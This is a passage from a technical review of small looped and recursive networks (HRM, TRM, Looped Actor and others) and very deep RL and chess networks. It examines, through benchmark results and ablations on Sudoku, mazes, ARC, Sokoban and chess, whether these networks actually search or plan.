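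More recursion improved accuracy only up to a point. TRM solved 63.2% of puzzles with seven layers applied per round, 81.9% with 20 and 87.4% with 42, but 84.2% with 72 and 85.8% with 84. HRM reached about 62% at 48 layers per round and fell to 57.5% at 168. Accuracy depended more on how training traced errors back than on depth. When TRM traced them through only the last update of each state, as HRM does, its accuracy dropped to 56.5%, almost the same as HRM's.

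The value of having two states is less certain. When Jolicoeur-Martineau kept only one state, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, whereas in Huang and colleagues' sequence, the second state added 1.8 points. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the Simple Recursive Model, which replaces the draft answer, *y*, with a direct connection from an earlier state. Its designers conjecture that *y* helps mainly by giving the network access to earlier steps. If so, separating notes from the answer would matter little.

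### What earns the ARC score

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmarks, tested HRM on non-public puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 32% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 41% its developers had claimed on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize says the drop on ARC-AGI-1 is larger than usual but does not suggest severe overfitting to the public set.

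ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept everything else, including the repeated rounds. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM, so HRM's two-speed design contributed little. The rounds contributed much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

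Most of that gain came from training with many rounds rather than from using them on the test puzzle. A network trained with up to 16 rounds and tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Further rounds in testing added less. The networks therefore seem to need only a short computation for most of the ARC puzzles they solve. Wang and colleagues also found that extra computation helps little on ARC but helps a good deal on Sudoku.

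HRM does not receive an ARC puzzle's example pairs as input, but trains on them and stores the puzzle's rule in its parameters. Each puzzle has an identification number with its own learned vector. ARC Prize later described networks of this kind as encoding a program for the task in their weights. HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose number it never saw in training, so its developers train it on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, but not on the test answers. It scored 31% when its training set contained only the 400 evaluation puzzles, and 41% when it also trained on 560 others.

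### How much 1,000 examples contain

The figure of 1,000 training examples excludes those made by altering existing ones, a practice called data augmentation. For Sudoku, researchers make 1,000 versions of each puzzle by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns in ways that respect the rules, so the network trains on about a million grids. This builds knowledge about the game into the data, because a person decided which changes leave a Sudoku valid.

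Augmentation does not explain the gap between the networks, however. The ordinary transformer had the same augmented data as HRM and solved no Sudokus. Wang and colleagues also made sure that no test puzzle was a rearranged training puzzle. On mazes they used no augmentation at all, and HRM still solved 74.5%. (TRM's 85.3% came with eight rotated and reflected versions of each maze.)

Augmentation also helps in testing on ARC. Both networks answer 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle, undo the alterations and submit the most common answers. ARC Prize found that 300 versions were enough for nearly the full score and 30 came within four points. Training on many versions mattered more than voting on many. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) argue that the original results do not show how much of TRM's score comes from its architecture and how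 much from computation in testing or from knowledge about the task.

A second objection is that each puzzle family needs its own trained network, and sometimes its own design. The MLP version of TRM has the highest Sudoku score in its table but solves no mazes. The grids within each family also have a fixed size, 9 × 9 for Sudoku and 30 × 30 for mazes, so none of the scores above tests extrapolation to larger instances. That kind of test gave the strongest evidence about the recurrent maze networks of Bansal and colleagues.

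### Filling cells without guessing

Wang and colleagues present Sudoku-Extreme as a test of search and backtracking. A Sudoku can also yield to constraint propagation, which removes impossible digits from each cell and never tries one out. Take one 3 × 3 block of a Sudoku, with three cells still empty:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
a b c
```

The empty cells must contain 7, 8 and 9 in some order. Suppose that the column below *a* already has a 7 and an 8, and that the column below *b* has a 7. Propagation fills any cell that has one possible digit left, then updates the others:

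| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 8 or 9 | 7, 8 or 9 |
| After filling *a* | 9 | 8 | 7 or 8 |
| After filling *b* | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each step needs the one before it, but the solver never considers an alternative. If *a*'s column had no 8, both *a* and *b* could be 8 or 9. The 7 would still have to go in *c*, but nothing in the block would settle the other two cells. If the rest of the grid didn't help either, a solver would have to search, which means putting 8 in *a*, continuing until some cell has no possible digit left, and then going back to try 9.

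A looped network could carry out propagation by storing the digits still possible for each cell in that cell's vector and applying the same rule on every loop, much like the networks that seemed to solve mazes by filling dead ends. Simple propagation may not be enough, since *tdoku* also propagates and still retracts 22 guesses per puzzle. But that number depends on the solver. Stronger rules, which reason about several cells together, can settle cells that weaker rules leave open, and a trained network might have learned some of them.

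To see what HRM does, Wang and colleagues decoded its answer after each step. In mazes, it seemed to mark several routes at once and then delete blocked or inefficient ones. In Sudoku, they saw something like depth-first search, with HRM entering digits and later removing them. They say a definite answer was beyond the scope of their work. A network that repairs rule violations wherever it finds them would also change digits and change them back, without keeping track of what it had already tried.

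### Sudden solutions and false ones

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's internal state on individual Sudokus and concluded that it looks more like guessing than reasoning. Averaged over the test puzzles, the error falls smoothly from round to round. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many rounds, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The average is smooth because the sudden fall to zero comes in different rounds for different puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that the number of wrong cells falls steadily over 16 rounds for HRM and other recurrent networks, while an ordinary transformer gets more than 30 cells wrong throughout.

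A sudden solution alone would not prove guessing, because a program that systematically eliminates possibilities might also print nothing useful until it finishes. Ren and Liu's better evidence is that the network's state hovers around one point during the plateau instead of moving steadily. They found that such points can be false fixed points, states that the network barely changes although the answer is wrong. In one example, a state that started nearer to the true solution reached it in one or two rounds, while a state that started nearer to the false fixed point stayed there for many rounds or permanently.

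HRM also fails on puzzles that need no search. With a single row or cell left blank, it kept a correct answer stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes never found the missing digit. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to training only on very hard puzzles. Adding a partly solved copy of each training puzzle removed the failures and raised the score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original failures are hard to reconcile with a general solving procedure, for which a nearly complete grid should be the easiest case.

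If HRM's starting point determines whether it gets stuck, more attempts should help. Ren and Liu gave it nine further versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, then took a majority vote among the runs that stopped by themselves. This raised accuracy to 73.2%, although relabelling should make no difference to a solver that has learned the rules. Voting among ten saved versions of the network from different points in training gave 64.2%. Combining all their measures raised accuracy to 96.9%.

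Ren and Liu also counted rule violations, such as a digit repeated within a row, in the answers decoded from states around a false fixed point. The count was lower at that point than at the states around it, so moving towards the true solution meant first breaking slightly more rules. HRM may therefore be reducing something like this count on every round, which would come close to the internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Ren and Liu call that conclusion premature. They computed the count from the decoded answers and did not find it represented in the network.

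### Networks that run until they settle

Fixed points became a design goal for several networks in 2026. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which has one state and one loop and receives the puzzle again on every loop, as the maze networks with recall do. It stops when the largest change in the state from one loop to the next is small relative to the state's size. It therefore needs no separate output that learns when to stop, and it runs more loops on puzzles with more empty cells. If the state starts to oscillate, as the state of the recurrent network DT-Net did in many mazes, FPRM takes only part of each step until the state settles.

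The other change concerns normalization, which rescales vectors to keep their values from growing out of control. HRM and TRM normalize after each layer has added its result. Movahedi and colleagues found that this keeps long loops stable but weakens the signal, so extra loops stop helping early. FPRM instead normalizes before each layer and uses learned factors to keep the state bounded. With 7 million parameters, it solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme, 87.0% of Maze-Hard, 47.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% of ARC-AGI-2. It beat TRM with attention by almost 20 points on Sudoku and by much less on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, but fell slightly short of that model's published score on ARC-AGI-2. Movahedi and colleagues suspect that HRM's two speeds helped only by giving the signal a shorter path. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts FPRM to reinforcement learning.

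In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) go further and make the network's state its prediction. The state gives a probability for each possible value of every cell. Their network, also with about 7 million parameters, reached 95.1% on Sudoku-Extreme and 92.0% on Maze-Hard.

Attractor Models, which also iterate towards a fixed point, may be an exception to the advantage of small networks. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents them as networks that keep improving with size where earlier recursive ones collapse. Their published Sudoku-Extreme scores are 54.3% with 7 million parameters and 91.4% with 27 million, but Movahedi and colleagues got 71.4% when they trained the larger model themselves.

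Huang and colleagues kept TRM's architecture and changed how it trains. Their Equilibrium Reasoners start each run from a random state instead of a fixed one and add a little random noise at every step. These changes are meant to make many different starting points lead to the right answer. After 16 rounds, the gain on Sudoku was small, from 84.8% to 86.4% of puzzles solved. But the network kept improving when given far more computation than it had in training. It solved 93.0% with 64 rounds, and 99.8% with 128 runs of 64 rounds each, started from different random states.

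To choose among the 128 answers, a program takes the run whose state changed least in its final rounds. This works only because the new training makes a settled state a good sign of a correct answer. In the original TRM, a state could settle on a wrong grid, and a majority vote sometimes chose better. The full procedure generates many candidates and ranks them, which is search even in the narrow sense of Taufeeque and colleagues. But researchers wrote the part that restarts the network and compares the runs, while the network learned to improve a single candidate and to settle when that candidate is probably right.

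Huang and colleagues also scored 93.0% on mazes, but on a new set, Maze-Unique, rather than Maze-Hard. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) explains that a maze in Maze-Hard can have several equally short routes, only one of which is the training answer, whereas every maze in Maze-Unique has a single route and no loops. Scores on the two sets are not comparable. HRM, for example, solved 74.5% of Maze-Hard and 0.3% of Maze-Unique. Removing the ambiguity makes it easier to study whether a network settles, but it also brings back mazes that dead-end filling solves without comparing routes.

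## Looped policies in Sokoban and Rush Hour

The DRC agents run the same number of ticks before every move, whether four boxes are still off their targets or the last one is a single push away. Looped Actor, a network from September 2026, adjusts the amount of computation to the position. It is a policy, meaning it takes the game's current state and gives a probability for each possible move. It stops looping once these probabilities settle, much as the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model stops once its internal state settles on an answer to a Sudoku.

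### When to stop looping

Looped Actor splits the state into tokens and passes their vectors repeatedly through the same block of two transformer layers. In training it runs between two and 16 loops, and it halts when the change in its move probabilities falls below 0.001. Nothing carries over to the next move, so the network has to compute its plan again each time.

Stopping when the output settles also works for networks like DT-Net, whose answer settled in many mazes although its internal state did not. But this can stop a network while its probabilities are still spread over many answers, as sometimes happened with the looped transformers of Kohli and colleagues. Such a spread matters less for a policy, because two moves can be equally good.

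The designers compared Looped Actor with three other networks:

| Network | Parameters | Computation before each move |
|---|---|---|
| Looped Actor | 0.5 million | one block, up to 16 loops |
| Single pass | 0.5 million | the same block, once |
| Untied transformer | about 8 million | 16 separate blocks, once each |
| DRC(3,3) without memory | about 1 million | three modules, three ticks |

The untied transformer does as much arithmetic as Looped Actor does at its maximum number of loops. All the transformers have a width of 128 and use the same training settings.

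### Two puzzles and twenty control tasks

The Sokoban agents trained on the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels for 100 million steps. The second puzzle was Rush Hour, in which the player has to free one particular car on a small grid where cars and trucks block each other. Each vehicle slides only forwards or backwards. Moves can be undone, so unlike in Sokoban, a mistake wastes time but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. The designers generated 2 million training puzzles and 10,000 each for validation and testing, all with optimal solutions of at most 15 moves.

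Looped Actor's success rate on Boxoban was roughly twice that of the untied transformer, which has 16 times as many parameters. Looped Actor also did clearly better on Rush Hour. The single-pass transformer learned nothing useful on Boxoban and solved some Rush Hour puzzles, but far fewer than the other two transformers. These results come from three seeds per network.

Looped Actor also beat a version of DRC(3,3) without memory between moves. Looped Actor's designers removed this memory to compare how well each network plans from the current state alone. Guez and colleagues designed the DRC to continue its computation from one move to the next, so we can infer little about the original agent from this result.

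The looped policy's advantage over the untied transformer disappeared on tasks that need less planning. These tests used four simulated environments in which a robot arm rearranges cubes, presses buttons or opens drawers, with five tasks in each. The networks learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. The table gives average success rates over five seeds.

| Environment | Single pass | Untied transformer | Looped Actor |
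|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 15.2% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| Three cubes | 2.7% | 47.4% | 50.1% |
| Button puzzle | 89.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Drawer, window and buttons | 24.2% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| All 20 tasks | 33.0% | 68.5% | 69.7% |

The overall difference of 1.2 points is smaller than the variation between seeds. Neither network did well on the hardest tasks, and the untied transformer was slightly ahead on some of them. For example, it swapped two cubes in 12.8% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for Looped Actor. Looping therefore saved parameters on these tasks without improving the policy.

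### More loops for longer solutions

In the Boxoban episodes it solved, Looped Actor generally computed longer on harder positions, with difficulty measured by the number of box pushes left in an optimal solution. The average number of loops rose almost without interruption from 6 with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In the episodes it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to difficulty.

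Positions with 19 times as many pushes left take less than twice as many loops, so the network does not plan one push per loop. The increase in loops could come from longer plans needing more search. But positions with many pushes left also usually have more loose boxes and more reasonable moves, so the probabilities may just take longer to settle.

The designers also tested whether the network's vectors encode upcoming pushes. They computed optimal solutions for 50,000 levels the network had not trained on, then trained small probes to predict a given future push from the vectors after a certain number of loops. There are 16 possible pushes (four boxes in four directions), so a random guess is right about 6% of the time.

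| Push to predict | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

Before any looping, a probe correctly predicted the next push 27% of the time and the sixteenth 16% of the time. Some of the gain in the first loop may come from ruling out illegal moves, because a random choice among unobstructed pushes matches the next push 42% of the time. The rise from 50% to 75% for the next push over the later loops is harder to explain this way. Distant pushes hardly became more predictable after the first loop, and the designers conclude that looping refines nearby decisions while the long-range plan stays coarse.

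This is weaker evidence of planning than Bush and colleagues have for the DRC, because they could change the DRC's route by changing its plan. Looped Actor's probes read all 101 tokens at once instead of a single square, and they predict an optimal solution, which the agent may not follow. Nobody has altered these plans to see whether the policy depends on them. The probes also don't show whether the network compares sequences of pushes or uses local rules to rule out bad next pushes.

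Another experiment used the same block but fixed the number of loops at 4, 8 or 16 for every position. Success rates were substantially lower with 4 or 8 loops than with 16. The stopping rule did no better than 16 fixed loops, but it made the agent over 60% faster because it usually stopped earlier. Its average of 6 to 10 loops was enough only because the network could run longer on the positions that needed it.

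### Problems that need more computation per move

*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz et al., 2026) proves that there are decision problems in which any policy with too little computing time does arbitrarily worse than one with more. In these problems, each state describes a computer program, and the rewarded action is the opposite of what that program would output on the same state within a time limit. Every policy that a computer can run is itself a program, so some states describe the policy choosing the action. If that policy always answers within the limit, the rewarded action in those states is the opposite of the one it takes. A policy with more time can simulate the program and take the opposite action.

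In a second theorem, the best policy with little computing time matches the optimal policy on every training task but fails on infinitely many longer tasks. The proof relies on the training set being finite, which lets a policy answer from a stored table. Such a table is the extreme case of a shortcut that performs as well in training as a real solution.

Looped Actor extends the construction to show when varying the amount of computation between states helps. It adds one bit to the state. If the bit is 0, the correct action is always 0, and if it is 1, the policy has to solve the hard problem. The hard states are so rare that they add at most one step to the average. For states of *n* + 1 bits, a policy that checks the bit first needs at most *c* × *n* + 1 steps on average, where *c* is a constant. An optimal policy with a fixed running time needs more than *n*² steps on every state, because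 it must allow enough time for the hard ones. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, that is 1,001 steps against more than a million. Sokoban need not resemble this problem, and the theorem does not show that training will find the policy with the lower average.

For their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues built a simpler recurrent network, the interpolation recurrent unit (IRU). Each step computes

*c*′ = *f* · *c* + (1 − *f*) · *I*

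where *c* is the internal state, *I* the new content and *f* a gate between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the old state to keep. They compared ten such steps with a deep ResNet of separate layers and a small feed-forward network. The ResNet has about five times as many parameters as the IRU and does about twice as much computation.

One group of tasks resembles Sokoban, except that the agent picks boxes up and carries them, so it cannot trap a box in a corner. The other is Lights Out, where the player has to reach a given pattern on a grid of switches, and pressing one switch also flips its neighbours.

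| Training task | IRU, 10 steps | ResNet | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry four boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the board | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Place up to two misplaced boxes out of four | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 3 × 3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

They also tested the networks on longer tasks than those in training, such as carrying boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. The IRU did better than the small network on every task and better than the ResNet on four. But success at Lights Out does not prove that a network is searching. The order of the presses does not matter and pressing a switch twice cancels out, so a program can find the solution by solving a system of linear equations, without trying alternatives.

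The IRU runs the same number of steps in every state. To estimate where this wastes computation, Ghugare and colleagues took a five-step policy on the first box task and measured how much reward it would lose by temporarily switching to one step. The loss was largest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero once most boxes were in place, which agrees with Looped Actor's use of fewer loops near the end of a level. *Recurrent-Depth VLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that stops iterating when its internal state converges. On some tasks, its success rate rose from zero with one iteration to over 90% with four, while on easier tasks extra iterations soon stopped helping.

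### Memory in place of layers

An agent can also spread its computation over several moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with and without a memory that persists between moves. The agents use ConvLSTM modules like the DRC's but run them only once per move. The researchers varied the number of layers, the width and the number of parallel modules in each layer, while keeping the arithmetic per move about the same. The table shows the share of 1,000 unseen levels solved after 50 million training steps, for the smallest and largest of three computing budgets.

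| Layers | Small budget, memory | Small budget, no memory | Large budget, memory | Large budget, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Agents with memory did best with four layers and nearly as well with two, while agents without memory needed eight or 16. A single layer without memory solved fewer than 5% of levels even with 58 modules side by side, so extra width did not make up for the lack of sequential steps. Adding more layers eventually hurt the agents with memory, and with 16 layers and the large budget, the agent without memory did better than the one with it. Anokhin and colleagues suggest that errors may be harder to trace back through many layers and many moves at once.

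The ConvLSTM was designed to have a memory, which could have put the agents without one at a disadvantage. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a simpler convolutional module. With this module, the two kinds of agent differ only in one connection, which feeds the last result into the next move. Again, the agents with memory needed fewer layers.

Probes like those Bush and colleagues used suggest that memory makes up for missing layers by letting an agent continue planning as it moves. At the start of a level, an agent with four layers had a more complete plan of its own path than one with two. The two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and both solved almost the same share of levels. Planning during the first moves only works if those moves are easy enough to make before the plan is finished. Anokhin and colleagues expect no such benefit where each step is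 a new problem that the agent must solve immediately.

### Tied weights, extra computation or easier training

The Looped Actor experiments give the most direct evidence that extra computation helps. The versions with 4, 8 and 16 loops have the same parameters, and the 16-loop version did best. Ghugare and colleagues likewise found large gains from adding steps to the same IRU, though performance on the box and Lights Out tasks often peaked at five steps.

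In reinforcement learning, a better policy also collects better training data, so extra steps might help only by improving the data. To test this, Ghugare and colleagues trained one agent on experience collected by another. A five-step agent improved greatly when trained on a one-step agent's experience, even though the one-step agent had performed poorly. A one-step agent trained on a five-step agent's experience did worse than a one-step agent that collected its own data. Most of the gain from extra steps therefore came from the network's ability to learn from its data, not from better exploration.

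It is less clear whether tying the weights helps. Separate layers can represent anything that looped ones can, so the untied transformer must have fallen behind on Boxoban because of training. Sharing weights may help because every loop trains the same block, or the larger untied network may have needed different settings. On the ring task of Sesodia and colleagues, an ordinary 32-layer transformer nearly matched the looped one when trained with a lower learning rate. The untied transformer on Boxoban also has 32 layers, and its learning rate was not tuned separately.

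Results from Anokhin and colleagues' convolutional agents are another reason for caution. If Looped Actor solved about twice as many Boxoban levels as the untied transformer, the transformer cannot have solved much more than half of them. Yet the untied 16-layer convolutional agents without memory solved 73% to 93% after half as many training steps. The architectures and training methods differ, but separate layers evidently do not prevent a network from learning Sokoban.

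The comparison between the IRU and the ResNet is even weaker evidence about tying, because their blocks also differ. Ghugare and colleagues adjusted the ResNet's learning rate separately on the box tasks, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for the IRU's advantage there. But when they looped a residual block without gates instead of the IRU, the block gained much less from the extra steps, while an LSTM did slightly better than the IRU. Part of the IRU's advantage therefore comes from its gates, which make it easier to preserve a partial result from one step to the next.

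## Very deep goal-reaching agents and large chess networks

The untied transformer fell behind Looped Actor on Boxoban, but adding ordinary untied layers can greatly improve performance on other tasks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to play chess. Larger networks did better in both cases, but neither group directly tested whether its networks search.

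Search is only one possible reason for such gains. A larger network may evaluate positions more accurately, estimating how promising a position is from its features without working out what comes next. It may also have better representations, meaning internal vectors that are close together when what they represent is close in the task. In a maze, a network that has learned how many steps each square is from the goal can simply move to the neighbouring square with the lowest number.

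### Learning which states lead where

Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, a method from 2022 that needs no hand-designed rewards. The agent tries to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, scores them. The critic turns the current state and action into one vector and the goal into another, and its score *f* is higher the closer the two vectors are.

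For each state and action in a training batch, the correct goal is a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. Goals from other attempts serve as wrong answers. The critic learns to reduce

loss = −log( exp(*f* for the correct goal) / sum of exp(*f*) over all goals )

Suppose there are three goals. The correct one scores −1 and the other two score −3. The fraction is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. Moving the correct goal closer or the wrong ones further away lowers the loss. The actor then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. The agent can also learn from an attempt that misses its goal, because the attempt shows how to reach the places it passed through.

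### From four layers to a thousand

The ten tasks involve a four-legged ant in mazes, a humanoid in the open and in mazes, and a robot arm that moves objects. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent (or the object it moves) spends near the goal. Earlier work mostly used four layers. Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and both parts of the critic together, adding ResNet-style shortcut connections around every four layers.

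| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid (open ground) | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest ratios come from tasks on which the small network barely scored. On Humanoid Big Maze, the score rose about a thousandfold, but the deep agent still spent less than 6% of its time near the goal.

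Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as eight layers on Ant Big Maze and 64 on Humanoid U-Maze. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-Maze, a 64-layer agent collapsed near the wall, while a 256-layer agent vaulted over it. Scores in the U-Maze continued to rise up to 1,024 layers, although the actor in that run had only 512 because actor training became unstable. The 1,024-layer run took 134 hours, compared with about three hours for a four-layer run.

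These jumps don't necessarily mean that the network acquired a new algorithm. The score counts only time spent near the goal, so an agent that learns to get most of the way there scores nothing until it gets close. An agent can also learn motor skills such as walking and vaulting without comparing routes.

Extra parameters can't explain the gains from depth. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues widened a four-layer network from 256 units per layer to as many as 2,048. This helped, but doubling the depth to eight layers at the original width helped more on all three. A four-layer network of width 2,048 has about 35 million parameters, while a 32-layer network of width 256 has about 2 million.

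Wang and colleagues also checked whether deeper agents did better only because they collected better data. They trained a deep and a shallow network on experience collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped with learning as well as exploration, but it could not make up for poor data, whereas the extra recurrent steps in Ghugare and colleagues' agent could.

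### Where depth did not help

The gains depended on the training method. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns to estimate future reward, did not improve with more than four layers, and neither did two related methods. Two imitation methods failed on the open-ground humanoid task and Ant Big Maze, though one of them improved with depth on Arm Push Easy. On the two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer contrastive agent never overtook SAC, which needed far less training time. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described contrastive learning as the main goal-reaching method shown to scale consistently with depth.

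Depth also helped little when contrastive agents learned from a fixed set of recordings. In two of three environments, performance dropped drastically as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers, and in the third it improved slightly. A general ability to search should help whether the data is fixed or fresh, so the benefit of depth seems to depend on how the learning objective interacts with fresh experience.

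### A map of the maze in the critic

In Ant U4-Maze, the goal is behind a wall, so the ant has to move away from the goal first. Wang and colleagues plotted the critic's scores across this maze. The four-layer critic's scores seemed to reflect straight-line distance to the goal, and were high near the start despite the wall. The 64-layer critic's scores were highest at the goal and fell gradually back along the corridor. An actor that follows these scores takes the detour without searching for it.

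Another experiment tested combinations of start and goal that did not appear in training. In a modified U-shaped maze, the agents trained only on starts and goals at most three units apart, while the test goals were on the other side of the wall. The four-layer agent reached only the easiest goal, four units away. The 16-layer agent had moderate success, and the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the hardest goal. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) describes this kind of stitching as solving new combinations of familiar states and goals.

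Learned distances alone can produce stitching, without planning. Suppose a critic's vector space puts A 2 units from B and B 2 units from C. If its vectors for B as a state and B as a goal are also close together, then A can't be much more than 4 units from C, even if A and C never appeared together in training. The shorter distances already limit the longer one, so the agent doesn't have to combine the two trips when it moves.

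The agents also don't have to work out a new maze. The input contains the same 29 variables in Ant Big Maze and Ant U5-Maze, although the layouts differ, so the network probably stores the layout in its parameters, like the networks that memorized one large star graph and then found paths in it. Adding a wall after training would help distinguish a stored map from search, provided the wall were visible in the input. An agent that relied on stored distances would keep walking into the wall, whereas one that searched could find another route, as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent did.

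### Shallower agents that caught up

Several later experiments got similar gains without as many layers. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, reran the contrastive method on seven of the tasks at depths from 1 to 64, with four seeds each. They compared it with a method that trains the critic's distances to match the time the agent took to reach a goal. A goal reached after τ steps should be at a distance of

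*d* = −τ × log γ

where γ is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, a goal 500 steps away gets a distance of about 0.5. The method pushes unreached goals to a distance of at least 1.

In all four ant mazes, a four-layer ChronoSRL critic learned faster than any of the older methods at any depth up to 64. In the humanoid tasks it needed eight layers, and only Humanoid U-Maze still clearly benefited from 64. In Ant Hardest Maze, the critic's distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the agent needed. Without the extra training terms, the critic's distances in Ant U4-Maze partly followed straight-line distance, much like those of Wang and colleagues' shallow critic.

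Better distances therefore account for part of what depth had provided, but much of ChronoSRL's gain came from choosing two actions at a time and predicting how long the agent will stay near the goal. Bohlinger and Peters also trained for fewer steps than Wang and colleagues on the three hardest mazes, which may have disadvantaged the deepest networks.

Other changes had similar effects:

- *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeated the stitching test with vectors in a curved space. Its 16-layer agents spent more time at the goal, on average, than ordinary 64-layer agents. Beyond 16 layers, average gains flattened in both kinds of space.
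- In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a two-layer agent that chose three actions at once matched an ordinary 16-layer agent on Ant Hardest Maze.
- *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trained agents to avoid failures such as falls. Eight layers did as well as or better than 64 ordinary ones on every task in its depth comparison, though more layers generally still helped.
- *ANCRe* (2026) rearranged the shortcut connections, after which 16 layers matched or beat 64.

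Since such different changes can replace many layers, most of these tasks don't seem to require a particular depth. Extra layers probably help the network learn good distances and movements from limited feedback.

Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, consider it unclear whether exploration and larger networks are enough for longer tasks. They add explicit planning, using a formula to place intermediate goals between the current state and the final one in the critic's vector space. The number of intermediate goals varies with the difficulty of the task. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes, and it did much worse when the number of intermediate goals was fixed. The researchers supplied the planning procedure, which works on representations the network learned.

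### Chess without a search program

Strong chess engines evaluate positions and search through possible moves. Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of this a transformer could learn to do in a forward pass. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move, usually around 30, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

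They measured strength in Elo points, a rating that predicts the result of a match from the difference between two players.

| Network | Layers | Width | Elo in a tournament of engines | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 95.4% |

The first increase is purely in width and the second purely in depth. Quadrupling the width multiplied the number of parameters by about 15 and added 234 points, for an expected score of about 79% against the smaller network. Doubling the number of layers only doubled the parameters and added 40 points, for an expected score of about 56%. The gains per doubling of parameters are about 60 points for width and 40 for depth, and the ratings are uncertain enough that the two may not differ. Depth therefore had no visible advantage over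 width at this scale.

The smaller experiments varied depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed, so deeper networks were also narrower. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues had reasoned that a deeper transformer might carry out more steps of a search. The eight-layer network solved far more puzzles than the two shallower ones, but adding more layers made little difference. With only 1,000 puzzles, the differences between the last three could be chance, and the narrower layers may have offset some of the benefit of depth.

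The amount of training data also mattered. With only 10,000 training games, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit. The overfitting stopped with 100,000 games, and larger networks then generally did better. Memorization can't explain the puzzle results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the main training set.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. Its tournament rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish version that labelled its training data. Search during play still raised the ratings of other networks, taking AlphaZero from 1992 with its value network alone to 2470, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, from 2418 to 2858.

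These scores could come from evaluating positions very well, without search. Stockfish searches to produce its labels, but a network can learn to predict them from patterns on the board. The puzzle results do not show whether the network searches either, because it sees the new position before each move of a solution and only has to judge one move at a time.

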